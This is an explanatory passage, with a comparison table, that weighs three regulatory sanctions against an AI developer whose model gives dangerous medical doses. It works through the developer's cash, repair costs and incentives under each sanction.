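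The regulator considers three sanctions. The first is a $40 million fine, due immediately. The second is a full suspension until the repair passes an independent test. This would save the developer $2 million a month on servers but lengthen the repair to eight months, because engineers would have no users to learn from. The third would suspend only the medical service and impose a $40 million fine if the repair hasn't passed the test within nine months. Under this sanction, the repair would take seven months.

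| | Flat fine | Full suspension | Stayed fine and narrow suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash after the sanction is imposed | $20 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Cost of repair and running losses | $36 million | $112 million | $49 million |
| Left at the end | $16 million short | $52 million short | $11 million |
| Access for engineers | Staff, records and all users | Staff and old records | Staff, records and most users |
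| Incentive to repair | Weak | Very strong | Strong |
| Public protection meanwhile | None | Full | Good, if the fault stays in the medical service |

After the flat fine, the developer can't afford the repair and may not want to make it either. If it faces $8 million in other losses and a 25% chance of a second $40 million fine, ignoring the fault costs at most $18 million on average, less than the $24 million repair. A guaranteed second inspection would strengthen the incentive to repair, but the developer would still be $16 million short. Paying the fine in four yearly instalments of $10 million would let it afford the repair, though patients would still get dangerous doses in the meantime.

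The full suspension gives the developer a strong reason to finish the repairs quickly, since it can't earn anything until they are done. But the developer spends $14 million a month and runs out of cash after a little over four months, halfway through the repairs.

Under the third sanction, the developer can complete the repair with $11 million left. If it does nothing, it will have $33 million at the deadline and lose all of it to the fine. The repair costs $28 million, so it is cheaper. The regulator would also need to ban dividends during the nine months, because paying the owners more than $11 million would leave too little for the repair.

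The margin is still small. If the work overruns by more than about six weeks, the developer runs out of money before the deadline. The regulator could help by checking progress every month and extending the deadline if an outside engineer confirmed that the developer was doing the work, but an extension would not provide more money.

A developer with $10 billion could afford the repair under any of the three sanctions. A stayed fine of $40 million would put little pressure on it, so the regulator would need a larger fine or a broader suspension.

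The third sanction also works only if the fault is confined to one service. If the model could give a dangerous dose in any conversation, closing the medical service would protect few people, and the regulator might have to order the full suspension, knowing that the developer couldn't afford to finish the repair. The model would then stay off the market unrepaired unless investors or another company paid for the rest of the work.
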